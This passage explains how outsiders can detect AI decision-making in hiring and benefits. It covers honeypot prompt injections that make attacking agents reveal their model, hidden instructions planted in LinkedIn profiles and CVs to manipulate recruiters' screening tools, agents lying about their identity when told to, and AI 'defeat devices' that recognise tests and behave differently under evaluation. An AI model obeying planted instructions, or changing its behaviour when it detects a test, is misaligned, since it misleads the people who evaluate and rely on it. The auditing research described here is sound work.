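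In about three months the servers recorded 8,130,731 interactions, among which Reworr and Volkov identified eight potential AI agents. One followed the instruction and had a median response time of 1.7 seconds. Another also followed it but often took more than ten seconds between commands, so they think it was probably a person. The project's public dashboard listed an agent as "confirmed" only if it passed both tests. These counts don't show what share of attackers used AI, because a single script can make thousands of attempts.

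The method could also miss agents. An agent that ignored the instruction would look like a script, and one whose model reasons for ten seconds before each command would look like a person. The threshold therefore needs recalibrating as models change.

### Identifying the model and its software

By late 2026, plain hidden instructions had become much less effective against AI agents. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) hid a request on a decoy server asking agents to report which model they ran on. In 30 runs with five models, no agent gave its own name. The agents generally recognised the text as an attempt to manipulate them, and some concluded that the server was a trap. They still sent 27 messages to the address in the hidden text, some empty and some with a false name. A defender could have learned from those messages that a language model was reading.

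The researchers instead asked for information as a normal condition of getting something the agent is trying to get. They named the method after the biblical story in which people gave themselves away by how they pronounced "shibboleth". One decoy service offers the passwords and keys for an electricity network's computers. To open a session, the caller must state which model it uses, then write a log entry, a risk assessment and a plan for undoing the change, much as a company might require of its own staff. In tests with the same five models, the caller gave the true model name in 14 of 15 runs.

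#### How well a question separates models

Pasquini and colleagues define the discriminative power of each request as the average total variation distance between the answers of every pair of systems. Total variation distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. To calculate it, add up the differences between the probabilities of each answer and halve the total:

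TV(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Suppose a form asks for the reason for a visit. Model A answers "maintenance" 70% of the time and "audit" 30%, while model B answers "maintenance" 20% of the time and "audit" 80%. The probability of each answer differs by 0.5 between the models, so the total variation distance is 0.5. If the two models are equally likely to be the visitor, the best guess from one answer is right (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 75% of the time.

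The average distance can be high even when nobody can tell some pairs of models apart. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, and if 100 pairs have a distance of 0.95 and five have a distance of 0, the average is still 0.90.

The researchers could not calculate the true distances, because the possible answers include any text a model might write. Instead, they had AI agents attack draft versions of each service, had another model sort the records without being told which agent had produced them, and interviewed the agents. A model then revised the service to make the records easier to separate.

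#### What the 90% measures

On two of the services, the method identified the right model out of 15 in 90% to 92% of runs, compared with about 7% for guessing. Most of this success came from agents giving their names. They often gave false names too, and 13 of the 15 models claimed at least once to be a particular retired version of Claude. The researchers compiled a list of such borrowed names and took the first declared name that was not on it. This step alone identified the right model in 88% of runs on one service and 90% on the other.

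The writing-style classifier was much weaker. It compares short sequences of letters in the agent's text with samples from each known model, and it was right in 45% of runs on one service and 54% on the other. It helped mainly when an agent had given no usable name.

The researchers then told six models to give a false name whenever anyone asked, and the agents did so in 92% of runs.

| Evidence used | Correct with no instruction to lie | Correct when told to lie |
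|---|---|---|
| Declared name | 95% | 8% |
| Writing style | 81% | 77% |
| Declared name, or style if there is none | 100% | 8% |
| Declared name only if samples of that model are on file, otherwise style | 100% | 79% |

Style worked better here than in the main test, but this test was easier because it used only six models and one task, and the classifier already had samples of those models doing that task. The improvement in the last row also depends on which false names the researchers chose. All three belonged to models for which they had no samples, so the rule ignored the names. The rule would have misidentified an agent told to claim the name of one of the 15 known models.

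A claimant could not easily do the same with a refusal letter. To identify the model behind her letter, Nadia would need letters that each candidate model had written for similar cases, preferably under the office's own instructions. The model behind an employer's chat assistant is easier to identify, because the applicant can question the assistant directly. Pasquini and colleagues describe an earlier method, LLMmap, that sends an application eight chosen questions and identifies the model from the answers.

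#### Identifying the agent framework

An agent also depends on a framework, the software that gives the model its tools and runs its commands. Pasquini and colleagues tried to tell four frameworks apart (Hermes Agent, OpenClaw, OpenCode and Claude Code) by how they handle ordinary events. Some frameworks hide parts of a password before the model sees it, each in its own way, so if an agent later submits the shortened password, its form identifies the framework. The decoy server also left a request unanswered for 150 seconds to record when the caller gave up or moved on, and checked whether requests arrived together or one after another.

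Using rules they wrote before the test, the researchers identified the right framework in 92% of runs. A strict rule was enough in 44% of runs, while the correct answer in another 47% relied on weaker signs that the model itself could also have produced. Claude Code ran only with Claude Opus 5, so the test can't fully separate their effects.

### Clicks, scrolling and mouse movements

A website owner can also watch how a visitor behaves without asking for anything. This could help applicants whose paperwork links to their own websites. If Nadia's claim includes a web address that appears nowhere else, any visit to that page probably comes from a person or program handling the claim.

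In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) compared seven AI browsing agents with 56 students on a website they had built. The agents could be recognized because they pasted text instead of typing it, jumped straight to a button without moving the mouse, or scrolled in sudden steps. The researchers' classifier detected all seven, while Cloudflare's commercial bot detection caught only one. But some people also paste text or navigate by keyboard. The classifier's test data included only about 109 sessions by people, so even a perfect score on them would not rule out a false positive rate of 2% to 3%. On a site with 10,000 human visits, that could mean 200 to 300 false alarms.

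Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, combined visitors' behaviour with technical details of their network connections. They distinguished six agent frameworks, people and conventional web crawlers with 100% accuracy, but only on their own site and with their own instructions. After a visitor's first three requests, the score was a little over 60%.

Identifying which model controls an agent is harder. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) assumed that the website owner already knew the visitor was an agent. They recorded the clicks, scrolling and timing of 14 models as these answered questions using Wikipedia and shopped on Amazon. They measured how well a classifier identified each model from these recordings using F1, a score that falls when the classifier misses a model's sessions or attributes another model's sessions to it. Scores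 ranged from 45% to 96% across the models, against about 7% for guessing.

These results depended heavily on the framework. When the researchers trained the classifier on one framework and tested it on another, its performance fell almost to chance. Training on both brought the score back to between 74% and 81%. In the Shibboleth study, which used writing style, performance fell by only three or four percentage points on an unfamiliar framework. A website owner who watches clicks therefore needs samples from each combination of model and framework, while one who can make the visitor write something may need samples only from each model.

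Neither approach can name a model that is missing from its collection. At best, a classifier can flag the visitor as unfamiliar, and Lugoloobi and colleagues found this difficult too. They could identify one model almost perfectly when they had samples of it. When they left those samples out, it looked more familiar than the known models on three of the four sets of tasks.

Adding random delays between an agent's actions also made it harder to identify. But the classifier recovered most of its accuracy once the researchers retrained it on delayed sessions, because it could rely more on where and how the agent clicked. An applicant who knows only when a rejection arrived has no comparable second source of evidence.

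### Hidden text in profiles and applications

Some job seekers have used planted markers against recruiters. Cameron Mattis, an executive at the payments company Stripe, suspected that AI was writing the messages he received on LinkedIn, so he added a line to his profile asking any language model to include a recipe for flan. NDTV's *Job Seeker Cameron Mattis Outsmarts AI Recruiters With Flan Recipe Trick* reports that a recruiter then sent him a message offering a job opportunity along with a full recipe. Tom's Hardware's *LinkedIn user hides AI prompt injection in bio to force recruitment spam* reports that another user's profile made recruiters' bots write in Old English and address him as "My Lord".

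A recruiter is very unlikely to put a flan recipe in a job offer unprompted, so the recipe was strong evidence that a language model had written the message using Mattis's profile. Anna Good reported in the Daily Dot that the experiment had confirmed that such models were screening profiles, but the evidence doesn't establish that, because a recruiter might have picked Mattis from a list by hand and used AI only to write to him.

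The marker worked because the recruiter's software sent text back to him. Most hiring software doesn't do this. If a program scores a CV, the employer sees the score, and the applicant gets a standard rejection or no reply. Nadia's "saffron" would fail in the same way if a model scored her claim and the office sent a template refusal.

An applicant could instead hide an instruction asking the software for a high score, but an interview invitation would be poor evidence that the instruction worked, since the applicant might have been invited anyway. Many applicants already do this to get ahead. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025) reports that the practice is so common that companies are updating their software to catch it, and that some recruiters automatically reject anyone who tries it. A recruiter who finds hidden text may not care whether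 the applicant wanted to manipulate the software or only to detect it.

Applicants may not know the hidden text is there. Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* notes that some may have used templates that already contained it. The researchers it describes chose not to test whether the hidden instructions changed hiring outcomes.

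## Submitting the same case again

Even if Nadia gets a template refusal that doesn't mention saffron, she can check whether the office would make the same decision twice. A consistency probe means submitting a case again, unchanged or with a trivial change, and comparing the answers. It relies on differences in how decision-makers respond to repeated cases. A fixed rule gives the same answer to the same input every time. People get tired, change their minds and notice different details on different days. Language models vary too, because they normally choose each word partly at random, and because a change of wording can change their answer even if the facts stay the same.

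Suppose ten of the welfare charity's clients have borderline claims, and each submits the same claim twice. On claims like these, officers repeat their decision 80% of the time, and the system that the charity suspects repeats its decision 99% of the time. If all ten pairs match, the likelihood ratio is

(0.99 ÷ 0.80)^10 ≈ 8.4

This favours the system by about 8 to 1. If nine pairs match and one doesn't, the ratio is

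(0.99 ÷ 0.80)^9 × (0.01 ÷ 0.20) ≈ 0.34

The evidence is now about 3 to 1 against the system. Each match multiplies the odds that the system is deciding by only 1.24, but a mismatch divides them by 20, because the system hardly ever produces one. Even ten matches leave a lot of doubt when automation is rare. If the charity starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the system decides these claims, ten matches raise it to about 48%.

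### How often people repeat a decision

The best evidence on human repeatability comes from experts who did not know they were seeing a case again. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners on 25 pairs of fingerprints each had judged about seven months earlier. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions, and most of the changed decisions became "inconclusive".

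Examiners almost always repeated their decisions on some pairs of prints and often changed them on others, mainly borderline ones. Resubmitting a clear-cut case is therefore useless for telling a person from a program. If Nadia had savings of £40,000 and the limit was £6,000, an officer would refuse her as reliably as a program would.

*Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) collects similar evidence about people who mark exams. In one study it cites, 28 graders using the same marking guide hardly agreed with each other, and individual graders were inconsistent when they re-marked the same work. But in British clinical exams, differences in examiners' strictness changed only about 1 in 25 pass-or-fail results.

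In a benefits office, a second application often goes to another officer, which makes a different decision more likely. But if the office's software shows the earlier refusal, the second officer may follow it. Ten matching decisions would then be weak evidence of whether a person was involved.

### How often models repeat a decision

Some AI systems are almost as repeatable as a fixed rule. Decision models, a recent type, choose among set answers and give each a probability without writing text. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, repeated 50 requests to five of them and got the same verdict 96% to 100% of the time. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports that answers matched across three identical runs for 92.3% to 100% of questions, depending on the model.

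One of these models, Jev, gave the same answer in every run on 98.1% of the questions, but its probability for that answer stayed exactly the same on only 45.1%. An applicant who sees only "accepted" or "rejected" would find such a system very consistent, even though a recruiter who sees the probabilities would notice them changing.

Chatbot-style models can also be stable when a question has a right answer. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested several models five times on each of 1,037 questions from a law school admission test. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2025, gave the same answer all five times on 92% to 94% of the questions. On a separate official test of 77 questions, the leading models made few errors, and they made the same ones every time.

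A repeated mistake is better evidence of a machine than a repeated correct decision, because careful people would also agree on the correct decision. In a study by Ulery and colleagues, fingerprint examiners repeated only 30% of their wrong exclusions and none of their four wrong identifications. If officers repeated 30% of their mistakes and a system repeated nearly all of its own, one repeated mistake would multiply the odds that a system was involved by about 3, compared with 1.24 for an ordinary match. However, a fixed rule also leads to repeated mistakes, and the charity would have to know the correct decision to recognize a mistake.

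Models are less consistent on questions of judgement. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) tested 19 model configurations by asking each the same moral questions about healthcare ten times. The median share of answers that matched a model's most common choice ranged from 63% to 84% across questions. If a model gives its most common answer 84% of the time, two of its answers to the same question will match only 71% to 73% of the time. At 63%, they will match 40% to 53% of the time. The models chose among five or seven options, so their answers would probably match more often if they could only approve or refuse.

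Setting a model's temperature, which controls randomness, to 0 does not always make its answers consistent. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked models which side should win in 500 disputes taken from real cases. Even at temperature 0, the models sometimes named different winners for the identical question. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

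The result of the charity's probe therefore depends on repeat rates that the charity can only guess. In the table, ratios above 1 favour the system.

| Officers repeat their decision | System repeats its decision | Ratio after ten matches | Ratio after nine matches and one mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99% | 8.4 | 0.34 |
| 80% | 95% | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 99% | 2.6 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 73% | 0.4 | 0.6 |

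If the system's repeat rate is 95% instead of 99%, the single mismatch is no longer evidence against the system's involvement. If the system is a language model that repeats its decisions less often than officers do, ten matches are evidence that an officer decided the case.

### Changing the wording but not the facts

Ten matches could also come from a fixed rule. To tell a rule from a language model, the charity can reword the claim without changing the facts. A rule that reads only the savings field will give the same answer however Nadia phrases her covering statement, but a language model's answer may change.

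Chen and Xiao (2026) measured this difference in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, using 102 invented job candidates in 17 occupations. They wrote each CV in five forms, including bullet points, paragraphs, polished prose and text with errors like those from file conversion, and checked automatically that every version kept the same facts. Each screening system scored the CVs one at a time, and the researchers recorded how often changing a CV's form altered which of two candidates scored higher.

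Six small open language models reversed between 29% and 46% of these comparisons. Two keyword-matching methods reversed 4% to 5%, and a control that counted fixed phrases and years of experience reversed none, as its design guaranteed. The models' rates include ties that became wins, so they would probably be lower for a screener that only accepts or rejects. Larger models may also be more consistent.

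Other tests suggest that the size of the effect depends on both the model and the case. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) added the kind of noise found in informal typing. This changed about 2% of a GPT model's verdicts, and one type of noise changed 12% of a Llama model's. The Llama model ran without randomness, so the noise must have caused its changes. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) asked models whether a verifier could check various conditions, then reworded the questions. Claude Opus contradicted itself on 33% of the borderline conditions but only 5% of the clear ones, and GPT-4o did so on 44% and 7%.

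Presentation affects people too, and Chen and Xiao did not test human recruiters. If rewording changes the answer, that is therefore evidence against a fixed rule, but not necessarily against a human decision-maker. The charity would learn more by submitting each version several times. An officer who is unsure about a claim would probably give mixed answers to each version, whereas a model with little randomness might refuse one version every time and approve the other every time. Officers could produce the same pattern if they found one version clearer.

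### Probes of hiring tools

Researchers, reporters and campaigners have tested commercial hiring tools this way. They all chose products that vendors sell as AI, so they measured how a known AI system behaves. None checked whether an employer was using undisclosed AI.

Rhea and colleagues (2022), in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, bought subscriptions to Crystal and Humantic AI, which predict candidates' personalities from their CVs or online profiles, and tested them with material from 94 graduate students. Crystal gave the same scores when the researchers resubmitted identical CVs, both immediately and a month later. Humantic AI's scores changed very slightly for two or three people when the researchers immediately resubmitted the same CVs.

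Irrelevant changes had much larger effects. For two students, Crystal's "steadiness" score was about 30 for a plain text CV and about 60 for the same CV as a PDF, and for two others the PDF roughly halved it. File format barely affected Humantic AI's scores. But when the researchers added a link to the student's LinkedIn profile, the correlation between old and new scores was between 0.08 and 0.69, depending on the trait. The two runs were about four months apart, which may explain some of the difference. These shifts alone would not prove that a trained model produced the scores, since a keyword program that misreads PDFs would also change its answer.

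Matching results can also mislead. Once Humantic AI's software had processed a document containing both an email address and a LinkedIn link, it stored the connection. The researchers then submitted a blank CV with only the email address and got the same personality score. An applicant who resubmits under the same address may therefore get a matching answer because the software looked up the person and did not assess the second application.

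*We tested AI interview tools. Here's what we found* (MIT Technology Review, 2021) describes a test in which reporters set up a fake job on two interview products, Curious Thing and MyInterview. A reporter who answered Curious Thing's questions in English scored 8.5 out of 9 for English competency. When she read a German Wikipedia entry aloud instead, she scored 6, and she scored 6 again when she repeated the test. MyInterview rated the German reading a 73% match for the job and transcribed it as meaningless English.

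The German answers are stronger evidence than the repeated 6, because an interviewer might give the same score twice, but nobody who had listened would rate her English on answers in German. A single absurd submission can therefore rule out a human listener. It doesn't establish that AI was involved, since a fixed rule that rewarded length would also have given her points. Curious Thing's co-founder replied that this was the system's first test in German and called the result valuable. A psychologist working with MyInterview said that its algorithm had judged her voice rather than her words.

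Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* describes a trial of two recruitment platforms, Talenteria and Manatal, in early 2026. The campaign group created ten identical listings for each of two jobs and submitted one of ten identical candidates to each. Talenteria's scores for the same legal CV ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. Manatal gave eight of ten technologist candidates a 28% match, but it gave one CV written by ChatGPT scores of both 55% and 78%. The group also gave Talenteria's automated interviewer the same scripted answers in 16 sessions, and the scores for the legal job ranged from 4.9 to 6.0.

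In a later round, Privacy International told Talenteria to reject candidates who scored below 6, but the software did not do so reliably. It rejected two technologist candidates who scored 2.83 but not others with the same score. An applicant who saw only these outcomes would find that identical CVs got different results and, using the arithmetic of the ten pairs, would wrongly conclude that a person was probably deciding.

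Talenteria replied that some of the results might not reflect its current product, which uses OpenAI's GPT-5 instead of a GPT-4-generation model. Recruiters can now override the scores, and the company said it did not intend the product to be the sole basis for rejecting anyone. It also said it releases a new version about once a month, so different versions may score two applications sent six weeks apart. Manatal did not reply. Privacy International used free trial accounts, which may differ from what paying employers use.

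A system can also be perfectly consistent because it barely assesses anyone. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested eight AI platforms and found that several that seemed unbiased could not distinguish relevant experience from irrelevant experience. Such a platform could look like a fixed rule in a consistency probe because it gives nearly everyone a similar score.

### A reason invented for each applicant

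Applicants who suspect that a hidden system refused them sometimes get a reason, but one reason proves little. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares a remote system to a club bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour. He won't admit this, so he tells a man in white shoes that the club does not allow white shoes. The reason fits the man, so he can't tell from his own case that the rule is false.

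A remote system can do the same automatically:

1. It makes its decision using whatever information it likes, including features that its operator wants to hide.
2. It builds a second model that uses only acceptable features and reaches the same decision about this applicant.
3. It sends the applicant the decision with an explanation of the second model.

The second model is easy to find because it only has to match the real one's decision about one person. For every acceptable yes-or-no model that refuses Nadia, there is another that reverses all its answers and approves her, so exactly half of all acceptable models fit her refusal. An office could use the same trick to present a trained model's refusals as the work of simple rules.

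An outsider can detect an invented explanation only by finding answers that contradict each other. If the office tells Nadia that it refuses anyone whose income varies by more than 20% from month to month, and then approves a client of the charity whose income varies just as much, the stated rule cannot be the whole rule. Le Merrer and Trédan call two cases an incoherent pair if they match on every acceptable feature but get different decisions. They prove that a system using hidden features always has at least one such pair, and that a system without them has none.

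Finding a pair of submissions that exposes a hidden feature can take many attempts. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on a public set of 1,000 German credit applicants and treated four features as hidden: employment, age, foreign status, and a combined sex and marital status field. Swapping all four for another applicant's values changed 4.25% of decisions, and swapping only sex and marital status changed 0.27%. They calculated that 99% confidence would require 160 pairs when swapping all four features and 2,555 when swapping only sex and marital status. A simple calculation from the average rates gives about 106 and 1,700, which is still more than any single claimant could submit. The operator can also limit the number of requests and ban people who exceed the limit.

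The proof assumes a system that always gives the same answer to the same input. Talenteria's scores moved by 1.73 points with no change to the input, so a contradictory pair could be due to chance. A tester has to find out how often identical cases disagree before drawing conclusions from a contradiction, and the same applies to tests that change one meaningful feature.

### Systems that recognise a test

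Sending near-identical applications also gives the operator a chance to notice the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected laboratory emissions tests and adjusted the engine to pass them. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road.

*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) applies the legal term for such software to AI. A defeat device needs an input feature that reveals the test, a concealed change of behaviour in response, and a better result in the test than in ordinary use. Ferrara's examples include Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. In April 2025, an experimental version briefly ranked second on LMArena, a public leaderboard for AI models, but Meta released a different version to the public. Ferrara also cites evidence that models can often detect when they are being evaluated, so an AI system might change its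 behaviour even if its operator did not plan it.

Repeated applications are easy to recognise, and an operator could respond in ways that mislead the tester. If the software stores its first answer and returns it to every duplicate, a language model whose answers vary will look like a fixed rule. If it sends duplicates to an officer, an automated office will seem to have people making its decisions. Both are ordinary ways to handle duplicates and need not be attempts to deceive. During Rhea and colleagues' audit, Humantic AI worked out what the researchers were doing within a week and offered to collaborate. The researchers declined. They had no reason to think the company had changed its system in response, but could not rule it out.

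To find a defeat device, Ferrara proposes keeping the task fixed and varying one possible giveaway at a time. The giveaways include test-like wording, the sender's apparent identity, the overall mix of requests, signs of monitoring, and technical details such as the account. If behaviour changed a lot with one giveaway and little with the others, that would suggest the system is reacting to that one. Ferrara has not yet tested the method, and it would miss any giveaway outside the list.

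The charity could also copy the road test by comparing the answers to its test claims with those its clients get when they reapply for their own reasons. The office is less likely to suspect that the clients' applications are a test. If the test claims always got the same answer twice while the clients' answers often changed, the office might be treating the two differently. The clients' circumstances may have changed between applications, so the charity would first have to check that each client's two claims contained the same facts.

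## Paired tests with matched cases

Once testers know how often identical cases get different answers, they can run a paired test, submitting two cases that match in everything except one feature. If the outcomes favour one version more often than chance would explain, the feature affects the decision. Researchers have long used this method to detect discrimination, and it works much better for that than for detecting AI.

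### How the test works

Suppose a researcher suspects that a retail chain rates applicants lower if they have been out of work. Job portals are better suited to a paired test than Nadia's benefits office, where submitting invented claims could amount to fraud.

1. She writes two CVs of equal strength for a vacancy, with different names and wording so that the chain doesn't notice a duplicate.
2. She tosses a coin to decide which CV gets an eight-month employment gap. If one CV is accidentally better, the coin will give it the gap half the time.
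3. She tosses again to decide which to send first, because the chain may fill the post before the second arrives.
4. She repeats this at 200 vacancies and records the invitations to interview.

| | CV with the gap: invited | CV with the gap: not invited |
|---|---|---|
| **CV without the gap: invited** | 40 | 22 |
| **CV without the gap: not invited** | 8 | 130 |

In 170 pairs both applicants got the same answer, so those pairs don't show whether the gap helps or hurts. McNemar's test, the standard method for such data, uses only the other 30. If the gap made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, and they should split about 15 to 15. They split 22 to 8, and the test statistic is

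(22 − 8)² ÷ (22 + 8) = 196 ÷ 30 ≈ 6.5

If the gap had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time (p ≈ 0.01). That figure is approximate, and an exact calculation based on coin tosses gives 1.6%. A common correction for small numbers lowers the statistic to 5.6 and raises the probability to 1.8%.

Measuring the size of the effect still requires the 170 other pairs. The chain invited 31% of applicants without the gap and 24% of those with it, a difference of seven percentage points. The eight pairs that went the other way are not surprising, since an employer may give different answers even to identical applications. Such noise should split evenly between the two directions, so it makes a real effect harder to see but does not, on average, create a false one.

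Testing many features increases the risk of finding a false effect. If the researcher tests ten features that make no difference, and accepts any result with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, she has a 40% chance of finding at least one apparent effect. The Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold for each feature to 0.5%, and the result for the employment gap would not meet it.

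### From housing testers to online applications

Fair-housing groups in the United States popularized the method by sending pairs of testers, for example one Black and one white, to ask about the same home. Two people never behave exactly alike, so researchers studying employers turned to written applications, which they can match more closely.

The best-known early study is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* According to Chicago Booth's *Racial Bias in Hiring*, they sent about 5,000 résumés in response to 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers between July 2001 and May 2002. They assigned the names at random, and résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with African-American-sounding names.

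In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters applied the method to individual companies. They chose 108 large employers and aimed to test 125 entry-level jobs at each, every job in a different county. They sent each job up to four pairs of applications, a day or two apart to avoid detection. Each pair had one application with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name. Employers responded to 24% of the more than 83,000 applications within 30 days, and Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points.

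Companies differed widely in how much they discriminated. The fifth that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black names, of which about one is expected to be a false positive.

This took a great many applications. With 1,000 applications to one employer and a contact rate of 24%, the standard error of the racial gap is about 2.7 points if the two applicants' results are unrelated, which is larger than the average gap. Pairing reduces the error because two applicants for the same vacancy tend to get the same result, but a journalist who sends 50 applications to one company will usually learn very little.

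### Heckman and Siegelman's objection

In 1993 the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman objected that matched applicants may still differ in traits that researchers cannot control. Even if these traits are the same on average in both groups, they can produce a misleading gap when they vary more in one group than in the other.

Suppose employers add to each résumé's score a guess about what it leaves out, such as reliability, and contact everyone whose total exceeds a threshold. The guesses average zero for both groups, but their standard deviation is 1 for group A and 1.25 for group B. If the matched résumés score one point below the threshold, employers will contact 16% of group A and 21% of group B. If the résumés score one point above it, they will contact 84% and 79%. A study using the weaker résumés will therefore find a bias towards group B, and one using the stronger résumés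 will find a bias towards group A, even though employers apply the same threshold and make the same average guess for both groups.

David Neumark, another economist, replied that researchers can measure the difference in spread if they also vary the quality of the résumés. In the example, raising a résumé from one point below the bar to exactly the bar increases group A's rate by 34 points and group B's by only 29. The smaller increase shows that the guesses about group B are more spread out, and the researcher can correct for the difference.

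Neumark's correction assumes that employers give both groups equal credit for the same qualification. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that callbacks rose more with résumé quality for white names than for African-American ones. That could mean employers' guesses about Black applicants varied more, or that employers gave Black applicants less credit for the same qualifications. Only the first explanation fits Neumark's assumption. The correction also needs résumés of different quality, which many studies do not use.

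The objection also applies to the search for AI. If two employers run the same screening software and one sets a much higher bar, their gaps could point in opposite directions. An outsider comparing the two would wrongly conclude that they used different systems.

### A difference does not identify its cause

The 22 to 8 split is good evidence that the retail chain penalises employment gaps, but the paired test doesn't show what causes the penalty. Recruiters who distrust gaps could produce the same split, and so could a fixed rule that deducts points for them or a model trained on the chain's past hires.

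The case of iTutorGroup, which hired people in the United States to teach English to students in China, shows how easily the two can be confused. HR Dive reports that the company immediately rejected an applicant who gave her real date of birth. About a day later she applied again, changing only her date of birth to a more recent one, and the company offered her an interview. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) sued in 2022, alleging that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. In 2023 iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle claims on behalf of more than 200 applicants, but denied the allegations.

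One pair is weak statistical evidence, and the order was not random, since she gave her real age first. The immediate rejection made it less likely that a recruiter had changed their mind. But the pair gave no evidence that AI was involved. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc* describes the software as "AI-aided", and many news reports presented the lawsuit as the EEOC's first over AI discrimination. The law firm Seyfarth disagreed in *EEOC's Settlement Challenging Simple Algorithm Provides Warning for Employers Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023), noting that the complaint mentioned neither AI nor machine learning, and that an employer that already has applicants' dates of birth needs neither to reject them by age.

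#### Looking for a sharp cut-off

A tester can check for a rule like iTutorGroup's by changing the feature in small steps. If a company invites women of 54 as often as women of 40 but never invites women of 55, it is probably applying an age limit. If the invitation rate falls gradually from 45 onwards, a person or a trained model is more likely to be judging age. A sharp cut-off does not prove that the rule was written by hand, because some trained models also produce one by splitting applicants into groups at particular values.

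The retail chain invited 48 of the 200 applicants with employment gaps, so it can't be rejecting everyone with a gap at every vacancy. It could still be deducting points for gaps, or rejecting everyone with a gap in some shops.

A knock-out question about work permits or savings gives the same result whatever the applicant's name. If matched applications get different results depending on the name, something other than that question must be responding to the name. Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026), in *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, sent 36,880 applications to 9,220 job advertisements in 2016 and 2017. The callback rate for Black men was 5.1 percentage points lower than for white men in management jobs, but only 1.7 points lower in office and administrative jobs. Across several measures, the gaps were narrower where employers could rely more on verifiable criteria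 such as tests and certificates. The jobs differed in other ways too, so a narrow gap is at most a weak sign that rules did the screening.

### Features that only software would notice

To learn whether software read an application, a tester can vary details that a recruiter would hardly notice, such as the file format, the spelling of a keyword or the style of the prose. The table gives expected responses, not measured rates.

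| What differs between the two CVs | Recruiter | Keyword rule | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF or plain text | Little effect | Large effect if the program misreads one | Large effect if the program misreads one |
| "JavaScript" or "Java Script" | Little effect | Often a large effect | Little effect |
| A skill's usual name or a plain description of it | Little effect if the recruiter knows the field | Often a large effect | Usually little effect |
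| The same facts and keywords in two writing styles | Some effect | Little effect | Possibly a large effect |

File format is the least useful of these for detecting AI. Crystal's personality scores depended on it, but a keyword program's scores would too if the program misread PDFs.

Varying the spelling of a keyword is more informative, but it mainly detects rule-based screening. If an employer invites applicants who write "JavaScript" and ignores matched applicants who write "Java Script", a program looking for the exact word is a better explanation than a language model, which would probably understand both. If the spelling makes no difference, the result fits a recruiter and a language model equally well.

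Writing style offers the best chance of telling language models from fixed rules, since Chen and Xiao found that small language models were far more sensitive to a CV's form than keyword methods were. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports a preference independent of the candidate's quality. A tester could have two chatbots write up the same facts with the same keywords. A keyword rule should score both versions alike.

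Recruiters also care about writing quality, so better results for polished versions than for clumsy ones would be weak evidence of AI. A consistent preference between two equally polished versions would be stronger evidence, especially if recruiters shown the same pairs in a separate test had no preference. The tester would have to guess which chatbot's style the hidden system scored higher, and the result could reverse if the employer changed models.

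### The same difference at employers that share a vendor

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes an applicant who learned that every firm he had applied to used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently detected his mental health condition and marked him down for it. A shared system like this should produce a similar difference between matched applicants at many employers, whereas a single recruiter's prejudice should affect only one employer.

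Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, looked for linked outcomes in internal records from the vendor pymetrics, covering about 4 million applications to 156 employers. Applicants played online games, and a machine-learning model for each position either recommended them or did not. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if their decisions had been independent and equally strict, only about 3% of these applicants would have been rejected all four times. The researchers' own comparison, which accounts for each position's rejection rate, also found more repeated rejection than chance would produce.

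They then ran the same analysis on the applications from the study by Kline and colleagues and found no excess. The contrast between the two data sets might suggest that linked rejections are a sign of shared algorithms, but part of it may come from the applicants. Real applicants differ in ability, and a weak one may be rejected by ten employers that decide independently. Kline and colleagues built their fictitious applicants to be about equally attractive, which removes most of that effect.

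Paired tests avoid this problem because the two applicants in each pair are equally qualified. Kline and colleagues found that racial gaps varied little between the vendors that run employers' hiring websites, and concluded that screening algorithms were unlikely to explain the differences between firms. This is evidence against a large vendor effect in 2019 to 2021, but only for the features they tested. They also filled in employers' personality tests with answers chosen to pass, which removed one point where software could have rejected their applicants.

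#### A test across two groups of employers

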